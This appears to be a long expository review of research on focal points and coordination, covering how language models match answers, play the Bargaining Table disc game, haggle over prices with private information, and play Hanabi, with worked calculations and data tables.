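Schelling extended the idea to *tacit bargaining*, in which people with partly conflicting interests must coordinate without talking. In one of his problems, two people each demand a share of $100, and each gets it only if the two demands total no more than $100. Both would like more than half, but each needs a demand that fits the other's, and an even split stands out. In another, two commanders each want to occupy as much ground as possible without a fight. A focal point can settle such a problem even if one side would prefer a different outcome, because holding out for more may leave both with less.

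### Matching by habit and matching on purpose

Two people can match without trying. If most people asked to name a flower say "rose", many pairs will agree although neither person has thought about the other. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) therefore compared people who simply named something with people who were rewarded for matching a partner. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for language models and borrows three terms from that work. *Primary salience* is what comes to mind first. *Secondary salience* is what a player expects to come to the other player's mind. An option has *Schelling salience* if some rule singles it out, whether or not anyone would otherwise have named it. The models answered 1 in 6% of cases when they just had to name a positive number, and in 79% when they had to match another model.

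*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compared two theories of how people find a focal point. According to *cognitive hierarchy theory*, a player predicts what the other would choose if they didn't think much about it, and then chooses the same. According to *team reasoning*, a player looks for the rule that would serve the pair best if both followed it.

Their experiments, in Amsterdam and Nottingham, used three instructions. Under "pick", participants chose an option; under "guess", they guessed what a partner would choose; and under "coordinate", both partners tried to choose the same option. If people coordinate by predicting each other's first inclinations, their answers under "guess" and "coordinate" should be similar, whereas team reasoning can make them differ. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory,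 so there may be no single human method for a model to copy.

The *coordination index* measures how often two randomly chosen members of a group give the same answer. If n people answer and m_j of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose ten people choose among five options, and six choose the first, three the second and one the third. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(10 × 9) = 0.4, so two of these people picked at random have a 40% chance of having made the same choice. The *normalised* index multiplies this by the number of options, which gives 2. Choosing at random gives about 1 on average, and unanimity among five options gives 5.

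### Models match largely because they are alike

Ballestero and colleagues gave 301 people and 16 language models twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a disease. They rewarded some people for matching a partner, some for differing from one, and the rest only for giving valid answers. The models received corresponding instructions, and each model did every task 50 times under each instruction.

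| Pairs giving the same answer, per cent | Just naming | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 36 | 52 | 8 |

Trying to match raised agreement by 17 percentage points for people, 14 for copies of the same model and 16 for different models. The figures for models are much too low, because the prompts told them to think thoroughly only when they had to match or differ. When Ballestero and colleagues repeated the naming task with that instruction, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. Against that baseline, copies gained about 27 points from trying to match, more than people's 17. But 45% is far above the 14% agreement among people who weren't trying to match, so most of the models' lead came from how alike their answers were to begin with.

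This similarity is a handicap when agents have to choose differently, as in Hayler and colleagues' collapsing bridge scenario. In their written reasoning, the models usually planned to name something obscure, but separate copies often chose the same obscure answer. They could have done better, since copies agreed only 12% of the time when Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points in either task, although the same information had greatly changed GPT-5.2's choices in Cat and Dog.

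### The questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham

Bardsley and colleagues' questions offer a fixed set of options, so they can be used to test whether models choose the same ones as people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave the 14 questions from each city to more than 20 models. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times for each of three random orderings of the options. In one Nottingham question, the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

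The table gives average normalised indices for people and for two families of models, Llama (three versions with 70 billion parameters) and Qwen (two versions with 72 billion). The last two columns show the effect of a prompt about local culture.

| | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
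| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

People agreed hardly more often than chance when they just picked, but much more often when they tried to coordinate. The models agreed more often than people when just picking, and trying to coordinate raised their agreement only a little. In Amsterdam, people did far better in the "coordinate" condition than in the "guess" condition, while in Nottingham they did about equally well in both, which suggests that the evidence for team reasoning came from Amsterdam.

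Aharon and colleagues conclude that, in Nottingham, people clearly outperform the models when guessing or coordinating. This is true when they pool the answers of seven models from three families, which is the relevant comparison for agents built by different companies. But the Llama models on their own outscored people, 2.50 to 2.18.

Some of the models' agreement may come from the order of the options. Suppose a model always chooses the first option, and a different option comes first in each of the three orders. Its 90 answers then consist of 30 for each of three options, and with five options the normalised index is

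5 × 3 × (30 × 29)/(90 × 89) ≈ 1.63.

That is well above the 1.20 that people scored in Nottingham when picking, even though the model's choices don't depend on what stands out. This habit would not help two agents if each saw the options in its own random order.

Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss sometimes behave this way. When asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to coordinate mostly chose Florida, while the models almost always chose whichever option came first. The models' reasoning often included the assumption that another language model would also choose the first option.

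### Agreeing with each other but not with people

Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the option most unlike the others. The models then nearly always chose Ontario in the question about places, because it was the only one outside the United States. In the "coordinate" condition they scored 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But even if models choose consistently among themselves and people do too, a model that chooses Ontario fails to match a person who chooses Florida.

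The same thing happened when the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models mostly chose chocolate and scored 2.71. When told to pick the odd one out, the models switched to winning nothing and scored 3.25. The prompt improved their agreement with each other, but on an option that few people would choose.

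Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the answers into four categories by what made them stand out. An option may be the only one with some property, the only one without it, the most extreme, or the central one around which the rest are symmetric. People in Nottingham spread their choices over three of the four categories, while the choices of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, concentrated on central options. Many of the questions have no obvious centre, so this finding depends heavily on how GPT-5.2 applied the labels.

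Aharon and colleagues also measured agreement in a mixture of answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. In the "coordinate" condition, the mixture's normalised index was lower than that of people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Only about half the pairs in an even mixture consist of one person and one model, so the drop in agreement within those pairs was probably larger.

The culture prompt for Nottingham told the model that it and its partner, a person, were both from the city, and asked it to choose what the two would like. With this prompt, the models chose Saturday night in nearly every run, as most people had when trying to coordinate. The culture prompt also reduced the loss in the mixture from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam and from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham.

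The prompt changed several things at once, because in the ordinary version the partner was another language model. It also raised agreement when the models were only picking, and for Qwen in Amsterdam this increase was larger than the one for coordinating. The prompt seems to have narrowed the models' answers at least as much as it improved their reasoning about a partner. But the smaller loss in the mixture shows that some answers moved toward what people choose.

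### More reasoning did not help

Aharon and colleagues varied how long two GPT-oss models reasoned. Longer reasoning did not reliably raise scores and sometimes lowered them. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list, much as GPT-5 mini had used its reasoning to justify conventions in Cat and Dog.

Extra knowledge could also lead a model away from the obvious choice. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Most people trying to guess a partner's choice said 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. With the culture prompt and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league. A local supporter might well think of that year, but a good focal point also has to occur to people who don't follow football.

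Searching for a missing person resembles Schelling's department store problem, except that the person may not be trying to meet anyone. Aharon and colleagues showed models terrain maps from 65 real searches for hikers and asked them to predict where each hiker was found. The best of four prompts about human movement and landmarks reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a salient feature, that prompt reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. GPT-5.5 judged this from maps showing where the hiker was found, so a search team could not have identified these cases in advance.

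### Dividing discs

In the questions so far, both players gain equally from a match, but in the *Bargaining Table* they also compete. Two players, blue and orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with numbered discs. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two squares without seeing the other's choices. If both assign a disc to the same square, the player who has that square gets the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of the disc's value.

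The usual focal point is the *rule of closeness*, which assigns each disc to the player whose square is nearer. One board has five discs worth 12 points in total, and the rule gives each player 6. If both players claim everything, each loses 2.4. If blue claims everything while orange follows the rule, blue gets its own 6 points and loses 1.2 on the contested discs, for a total of 4.8. Claiming more than the rule assigns therefore earns more points only if the other player gives up discs near their own square.

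With k discs, each player has 2^k possible assignments, so there are 2^k × 2^k = 4^k joint strategies. Of these, 2^k are equilibria, the ones in which the players agree about every disc. Aharon and colleagues give the number of joint strategies as 2^(k+1), which is correct only for a single disc. With five discs there are 1,024 joint strategies and 32 equilibria, so two players choosing at random would agree on every disc with probability 1 in 32, not 1 in 2 as Aharon and colleagues' count implies.

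### What one disc is worth claiming

Suppose a single disc is worth 10 points, and the other player concedes it with probability p. Claiming it is worth

10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2.

Conceding it earns nothing if the other player claims it. If the other player concedes it too, the two assignments disagree and each player loses 2. Conceding is therefore worth −2p, and claiming is better if

12p − 2 > −2p, or p > 1/7.

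So a player should claim the disc if there is more than about a 14% chance that the other player will give it up. The disc's value cancels out, so the threshold is the same for a disc worth 1. If the penalty for disagreement is a fraction d of the disc's value, the threshold is d/(1 + 2d), which rises to 32% when d is 90%.

With the penalty fixed, the right move depends only on how greedy a player thinks the other is. But if each player thinks the other will concede one time in five, both should claim the disc, and each will lose 2 points.

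### Estimating the other player's greed

*Social value orientation*, one kind of hidden disposition, is how much weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own. Psychologists commonly measure it with a slider on which the person chooses among ways of dividing money or points with someone else. The choices give an angle, where a higher angle means more concern for the other person and 45 degrees means equal weight on both outcomes.

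Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance*, built programs that use this measure. They recorded 93 students on ten boards, 41 as blue and 52 as orange, and let several programs play against the recordings. A cooperative agent always followed the rule of closeness, and a greedy one claimed every disc. A third followed the rule against students whose angle was above 22.5 degrees and claimed every disc against the rest. The programs received each student's orientation from the student's answers to six slider questions, rather than inferring it from play. The students did not have this information about each other.

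A fourth program, the adaptive agent, estimated how likely each student was to follow the rule on each board. It based the estimate on the student's orientation and five features of the board, such as how clearly the discs belonged to one side and what share the rule gave the student. It then followed the rule with that probability and otherwise claimed everything.

Mizrahi and colleagues trained the predictor on data from 38 other students, who each played ten random boards. The predictor was right 85% of the time with the orientation measure and 68% without it. These students followed the rule on only about a third of the boards, so a predictor that always guessed "no" would have been right 66% of the time. The board features alone therefore barely improved the predictions, and the hidden disposition seems to have mattered a great deal.

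However, Mizrahi and colleagues split the data for this check randomly by observation rather than by student. If few students had exactly the same angle, the program could have used the angle to identify students whose other games it had been trained on. Some of the 85% may reflect this identification rather than a general link between orientation and play.

Aharon and colleagues later reconstructed both players' payoffs from the recordings and added GPT-oss. The table shows average totals over the ten boards, with the program as blue and a recorded student as orange. If both players followed the rule, each would earn 52.

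| Blue player | Blue's points | Orange student's points |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Cooperative agent | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| Greedy agent | 37.5 | −11.1 |
| Agent with orientation cutoff | 36.7 | −11.2 |
| Adaptive agent | 36.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 |

Students playing each other earned only about half of what they could have earned by following the focal point. The one-disc calculation explains why the greedy agent beat the cooperative one. The greedy agent earned 5.8 points more by claiming discs, worth about 52 points, that the cooperative agent would have left to the students. That gain implies that the students gave up about 22% of the discs' value, above the one-in-seven threshold. When the program played orange, the greedy agent's lead was smaller, and the same calculation gives about 18%.

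Mizrahi and colleagues reported that the adaptive agent earned more than any other, but in the reconstruction the greedy agent was slightly ahead. The adaptive agent also wastes some of its information by choosing between policies at random, when it would do better to always use the one it expects to earn more on a given board. But it left its partners much better off than the greedy agent did. The agent with the cutoff should have too, because it cooperated with some of the students, so the −11.2 in its row is probably an error.

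### How GPT-oss divided the discs

GPT-oss came closest to the cooperative agent. Aharon and colleagues tested its 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions under five prompts. One prompt gave only the rules. The other four also instructed the model to maximise the joint total, maximise its own payoff, anticipate the other player and prefer discs they were unlikely to want, or consider the four properties that make an option stand out.

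| Prompt | 20B: model | 20B: student | 120B: model | 120B: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 28.5 | 18.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Joint total | 29.9 | 18.1 | 29.1 | 32.9 |
| Own payoff | 25.3 | 15.0 | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| Anticipate the other | 24.3 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 33.3 |
| Four properties | 26.9 | 9.6 | 28.7 | 30.2 |

When given only the rules, the larger model earned no more than the smaller one, but the student paired with it earned 13 points more than the student paired with the smaller model. The larger model contested fewer discs without reducing its own payoff. Longer reasoning again made little difference.

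The larger model earned slightly less when told to maximise its own payoff than when told nothing. Claiming every disc would have earned it about ten points more. The students' high payoffs show that it still left them most of the discs near their square. It may have overestimated how firmly people defend those discs, or it may not have calculated what claiming them would earn. Aharon and colleagues did not ask the model what it expected the other player to do, so we can't tell from the results whether it predicted badly or failed to act on a good prediction. Telling the model to anticipate the other player did not raise its payoff either, and with the smaller model this instruction mainly helped the students.

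A program playing against a language model might not find a stable orientation to estimate. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested eight models in a game where two players take turns either taking 75% of a growing pot or passing. Models told to act with a higher orientation generally waited longer before taking the money, as more prosocial people do. But when Saponara and colleagues measured the models' own orientation with the slider questions, the result changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. Play without an assigned orientation also varied. In the version that could end in an even split, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always took the money from the third turn on.

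In the Bargaining Table, the program played against students' recorded choices, but this matters less than it did in Yang and colleagues' crossing study. Both players choose at once, and Mizrahi and colleagues showed the students no results between boards, so live students could not have reacted to the program either. With feedback, they would soon have noticed an opponent that claimed every disc. A student certain of facing such an opponent would lose least by conceding every disc, but might prefer to accept the 20% penalty to deny the program its points.

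## Bargaining when offers are the only signal

Two people haggling over a price see each other's offers and refusals before deciding what to do next, unlike players in the Bargaining Table. Each wants to know the other's *reservation price*, or limit, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. If the buyer's limit is above the seller's, any price in between benefits both. The difference between the limits is the *surplus*, and the price determines how they share it.

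### What refusals and concessions reveal

Suppose a seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100, and the seller accepts any price above cost. Before any offers, the buyer should expect a cost of 60. If the seller refuses 60, the cost must be between 60 and 100, with a mean of 80. An asking price sets an upper bound on the cost. If the seller then asks for 90, the cost must be between 60 and 90, with a mean of 75.

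A refusal is weaker evidence of a high cost if some sellers refuse in order to look tough. Suppose half the sellers who could profitably accept 60 turn it down. The probability that a refusing seller's cost is above 60 is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, and the expected cost is ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 40, or about 67. If every seller refuses, the buyer learns nothing and should still expect a cost of 60. The asking price is still an upper bound on the seller's cost, because a bluffing seller has a reason to ask for more than its cost but none to ask for less.

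Sellers may also refuse because they expect a better offer. Say the buyer values the item at 100 and will make one final offer after a refusal, and waiting halves what a deal is worth to the seller. After a first offer of 60, each side's plan is the best response to the other's if sellers with costs below about 47 accept and the rest wait for a final offer of about 73. A seller with a cost of 46.7 gains 13.3 either way, since 60 − 46.7 is half of 73.3 − 46.7. When sellers wait like this, a refusal of 60 implies a mean cost of about 73 instead of 80. The less sellers lose by waiting, the more of them refuse, and when they lose nothing, a refusal reveals nothing.

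The pace of concessions can also help reveal a partner's limit. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests negotiating agents against a scripted partner that gives up some fraction of the distance between its last offer and its limit each round. If a seller using a fixed fraction asks for 100, then 90, then 82.5, each step is three quarters of the one before. The remaining steps would add up to 22.5, so the limit must be 60. The simulator makes this harder by adding noise and by letting the fraction depend on the partner's urgency, its stance and how the other side has been conceding, so a seller that has almost stopped moving may be close to its limit or just stubborn.

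### Why the side that knows less can do better

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had two copies of a model haggle over ten cheap goods. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer submits a bid and the seller an ask at the same time, normally with a message. Once the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal is always possible. Each agent knows its own limit. Depending on the condition, both, one or neither also know the other's limit, and an agent that doesn't is told only its range.

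Economic theory for similar games predicts that when only one side is informed, that side will take most of the surplus. With all five models, the uninformed side took most of it instead. In the main runs with GPT-5.2, the buyer took 66% when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller took 62% when only the buyer knew them.

The average offers across the five models show how this happens. When the seller's limit is $1.60, the buyer's is $2.60, and both know both limits, the buyer typically opens at $1.72 and the seller at $2.48, and they meet at about $2.06. A buyer that does not know the seller's limit opens at about $1.31, which is below that limit, and its last bid is only about $1.96. The informed seller opens at about $2.42 and comes down to about $1.92. They trade near $1.94, and the buyer gets about 66% of the surplus.

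An uninformed agent's opening offer was beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of games, compared with 5–7% when both agents were informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues liken this ignorance to a commitment to a tough position, and cite Schelling's remark that weakness in bargaining is often strength. But a tough opening helps only if the other side gives way. The seller in the example knows that the buyer can afford $2.60, so it could hold out for much more than $1.94. Because it doesn't have to infer anything, its poor result comes entirely from how it uses what it knows.

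The rules of the game probably contribute as well. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) draws costs and values from the same range of 20 to 100 as the example above. In its shortest game, one side makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse. When GPT-5.1 sellers made the offer, they took 69% of the surplus if both sides knew only that a deal was possible, and 97% if both knew each other's exact limits. When the buyer made the offer and both knew the limits, the seller got 0.4%. Even an agent that alone knows both limits can end up with less than its uninformed partner if it moves second. With simultaneous bids and asks, neither side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so knowing the other's limit is harder to exploit.

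### Taking the messages away

All the games described so far allowed messages, so persuasion might explain the results. To test this, Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran a separate set of GPT-5.2 games, 80 with messages and 80 without in each condition. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 67.8% with messages to 59.5% without, which roughly halved its advantage over an even split. When only the buyer knew both limits, the seller's share fell from 57.3% to 55.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

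The uninformed side therefore still came out ahead when the agents could see only each other's offers. The gains from adding messages went mainly to the uninformed buyer, even though a judge model had rated informed agents' messages in the main runs as misleading overall. Sending misleading messages apparently did not help the informed sellers.

The test covers one commercial model playing against itself, with limits that never overlap. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, showed no advantage for an uninformed buyer, with or without messages. Wider ranges, where a deal might be impossible, would test whether agents still open so aggressively when they risk losing the sale.

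Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, removed messages from a more complicated negotiation. A manufacturer and a retailer take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Each unit costs 30 to make and retails for 60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The hidden fact is the state of demand rather than a limit price, but it determines how much the retailer can afford to pay for a given quantity.

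An opening offer can reveal a buyer's demand. In the games with messages, buyers that moved first asked for an average of 78 units when their demand was high and 42 when it was low. A high-demand buyer might do better by asking for less and passing as a low-demand one, which is called pooling in signalling games. Liang and Xu found signs of such imitation in about 14% of high-demand buyers' turns. It was rarest when buyers were impatient, although the theory predicts the most imitation in that case.

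Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played 240 games against a copy of themselves with messages and 240 with offers alone:

| | With messages | Offers only |
|---|---|---|
| Games ending in agreement | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Share of the largest possible joint profit | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |

Messages helped a little, but the numbers in the offers helped much more. Bargaining was slow both with and without messages, compared with the 1.25 rounds that perfectly rational players would need on average.

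The division of the surplus differed by provider. With messages, buyers took an average of 40% in games between OpenAI models, 50% between Google's and 70% between Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu report that this pattern persisted without messages, so it can't come from language alone. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change when messages were removed. Among the others, the GPT-5-mini buyers' share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while the split moved in the seller's favour for two Gemini models.

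The provider averages also combine very different models, with Qwen's covering a range from 53% to 91%. When the three companies' strongest models played each other with messages allowed, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller. As with GPT-oss in the Bargaining Table, this result alone can't show whether the model misread the other side or conceded too easily.

### What training changes

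*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which neither side knows whether a profitable deal exists. Agents can send messages, but they make binding offers through a separate command, so a program can follow the bargaining without interpreting any text. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, the most successful model opened far from its limit and then conceded enough to reach a deal. It had the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of deals.

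A gradually falling price works because buyers with high limits may accept early, while those with low limits buy later at a lower price. The seller charges them different amounts without first working out which kind of buyer it faces.

Bergemann and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of artificial negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. They then learned by trial and error against a fixed, stronger model. The deal rate recovered, but the models lost some of the extra surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal at a loss.

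The first stage also made the models' share of the surplus more similar across cheap and expensive items, including against opponents they had not met in training. Bergemann and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to bargain in proportion to an item's value rather than memorising prices. But a seller can do this without estimating the buyer's limit. For example, it could always open at 40% above its cost and give up a tenth of that markup each round.

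Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on profit alone, using two learning methods, GRPO and CISPO. When messages were allowed and only the seller knew both sides' price limits, sellers trained with CISPO closed at an average price slightly above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. When only the buyer knew both limits, removing messages cut these sellers' deals from 63% of games to 2.5%, because their offers were too aggressive to succeed without reassuring words.

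The results for trained buyers are less clear. In the same condition, buyers trained with CISPO lost their price advantage without messages, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that training a buyer exploits the text channel. But buyers trained with GRPO got the same prices with or without messages, so in this condition the conclusion holds for only one of the two training methods.

### Good deals without good estimates

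The comparisons with and without messages measure prices, agreements and speed, so they cannot show what an agent believed about the other's limit. Zhang and colleagues measure this directly by having the model report its estimate of the scripted partner's limit, urgency and stance in each round, along with its next move. But the partner also sends messages, so their test doesn't isolate what the model infers from offers alone.

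Thirteen models and three programs with fixed concession strategies each played the same 1,800 negotiations. The table shows some of the results. The error combines all three estimates, and lower is better.

| Agent | Share of surplus won | Error in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60% | 0.212 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 0.251 |
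| Concedes 30% each time | 39% | – |

The program in the last row moves 30% of the remaining distance toward its own limit with each offer. It forms no beliefs about its partner, yet it reached agreement in 99.9% of the cases where a deal was possible and won twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. Grok had the most accurate beliefs of the thirteen models but won less than Gemini, which had the least accurate. An agent also needs no insight into its partner to avoid impossible deals, because it only has to stay within its own limit.

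The combined error stayed level or rose over ten rounds for every leading model, even though each round brought new evidence. Most of the error came from misjudging the partner's stance, so estimates of the limit may still have improved.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian observer would assign to the partner's type. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and a near-optimal policy, while revealing the true type made the model outperform that policy. The probabilities may have helped so little because the model had already inferred similar ones, or because it couldn't plan around a range of possible limits, which is much harder than acting on a known limit. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either kind of help, so its main problem was choosing good moves.

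A similar gap appears when the hidden information is the other side's priorities. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. Another model extracted each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. Agents given a summary of the other side's priorities usually described them correctly by the middle of the negotiation. But telling only the seller about the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's score from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is the ideal outcome, and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller mostly used the information to accommodate the buyer. The final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price.

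Habit could explain many of these results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, bargaining style differed much more between models than it did when the same model faced different kinds of partner. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes the same rigidity in older models, whose deals tended to favour either the buyer or the seller whatever the scenario. An agent that habitually opens high and concedes slowly will often get a good price, even if it has learned nothing from the other side's offers.

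## Hanabi: reading intention from restricted hints

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players share one score, so unlike many bargainers, they have no reason to mislead each other. They can send each other messages, but the rules restrict these so tightly that players must infer much of what they need to know.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold five cards facing outward, so that each sees the other's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25. On her turn, Alice can play a card, discard one or give a hint. If she plays a card that doesn't fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing the third ends the game. Giving a hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and discarding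 a card restores one. When the deck runs out, everyone gets one more turn.

A player gives a hint by naming one colour or number and pointing out every matching card in a partner's hand. Alice can tell Bob "these two are red" or "this one is a 3", but she can't tell him to play a card or keep it. Hints are explicit but narrow, so players coordinate through what the hints imply.

### What a hint implies

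Suppose the red stack stands at 1 and Bob can see no other red cards. Alice tells him that his newest card is his only red one. Taken literally, her hint leaves nine possible cards: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 fits on the stack, so playing the card has a 2/9 (22%) chance of success.

But Alice can see the card, and she chose to use a token on it. Suppose she would give this hint 60% of the time if the card were playable and 5% of the time if it were not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 2 to 7 by 12, giving 24 to 7, or a 77% probability that the card is playable. If Alice hints red only when the card is playable, Bob can be certain that it is. If she uses such hints to protect cards he must not discard, playing it could lose the team a life.

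*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured how much people rely on such inferences. For every card played in 425 two-player online games, it computed the probability of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The average was 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the plays failed. On the same turns, the card that looked safest on literal content would have failed 15.6% of the time, so the players did better by choosing cards that looked riskier. Some may also have learned something from a partner's hesitation, the main evidence in The Mind.

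A hint can even prompt a player to play a card that it doesn't point to. Suppose every stack stands at 1 and Alice points out a 3 in Bob's hand. He can't play it yet, so he may conclude that he also holds the 2 that must come first. By convention, he assumes the 2 is a particular card, such as his newest unhinted one, and plays that. Experienced players call this a *finesse*.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* reports that people rarely fail at plays of this kind. When they played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about a different card, 5.7% of the plays failed, against a literal probability of failure of 69.6%. The most advanced off-belief learning agents in that comparison fail only 0.8% of the time when they play a card immediately after a direct colour hint, against a literal probability of 41.1%, but they hardly ever attempt a finesse.

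These inferences depend on how the partner chooses hints. Fukushima and colleagues also examined games between people and three rule-based programs. Judged only by the literal content of the hints, the cards people played had about a 40% chance of failing with each program. The actual failure rate was 17.6% with a program that chose hints to prompt a particular action, and 34.4% with one that gave informative hints without such an aim. When people with program partners played cards that no hint had pointed to, 84.3% of the plays failed, more than the 72.2% expected from literal content. People may have been reading meanings into the hints that the programs had not put there.

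### Specialised learners and the first language models

Specialised programs learned Hanabi by playing huge numbers of games with copies of themselves, and by 2021 several scored about 24 out of 25 in two-player games. Many scored much lower with partners they hadn't trained with. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Simplified Action Decoder, one such program, averaged 23.7 with a copy of itself but only 11.3 and 8.0 with two off-belief learning agents. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 with a copy of itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with the same two agents. Each average comes from only three games, but the Simplified Action Decoder's drop is too large to dismiss.

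Agashe and colleagues also tested models in a simulated kitchen where both players can see everything. GPT-4-turbo outscored the trained agents in three of five kitchen layouts, but in the main Hanabi test it scored only 13.3 when paired with a copy of itself. Agashe and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to reason about a partner's beliefs in Hanabi and to the serious consequences of mistakes.

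The GPT-4-turbo agent wrote down an interpretation of its partner's actions before choosing a move, then checked the move for fatal errors. Removing the interpretation step lowered the score from 13.3 to 10.3. With both steps removed, the score fell to 4.3 and the team lost all three lives in every game. These results suggest that avoiding fatal errors mattered at least as much as interpreting the partner's actions.

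### Seventeen models with three kinds of support

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five. Every player in a team was a separate copy of the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size, with the same ten shuffles for every model. A team that lost all its lives kept the points it had already scored.

Ramesh and colleagues used three setups. In *Watson*, the model receives only the state of the game: the visible cards, the discards, the remaining tokens and lives, and what hints have directly revealed about each card. This tests how well it plays using its own knowledge of Hanabi.

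In *Sherlock*, the game program also lists every colour and number each card could still have, given the hints so far. For example, if Alice points out Bob's red cards, the program rules out red for the rest of his hand. This does most of the deduction for the model, which mainly has to choose a good move. The prompt adds strategic advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities before it moves.

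In *Mycroft*, the model has to keep track of the game on its own. It receives only the direct hints about its own cards and the notes it wrote on its previous turn, including what it thinks each player knows. Comparing Mycroft with Sherlock shows roughly how much worse a model plays when it must maintain its own beliefs from turn to turn.

None of the three setups isolates Bob's inference about Alice's intention. The lists in Sherlock contain only the literal consequences of hints, so a model could use them perfectly and still fail to infer that a hinted card is meant to be played.

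Models that reason before answering generally scored above 13, while the others scored below 10. Scores mostly fell as teams grew, with the best models averaging about 15 to 18 depending on team size. In Sherlock, for example, Grok-3-mini scored 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four.

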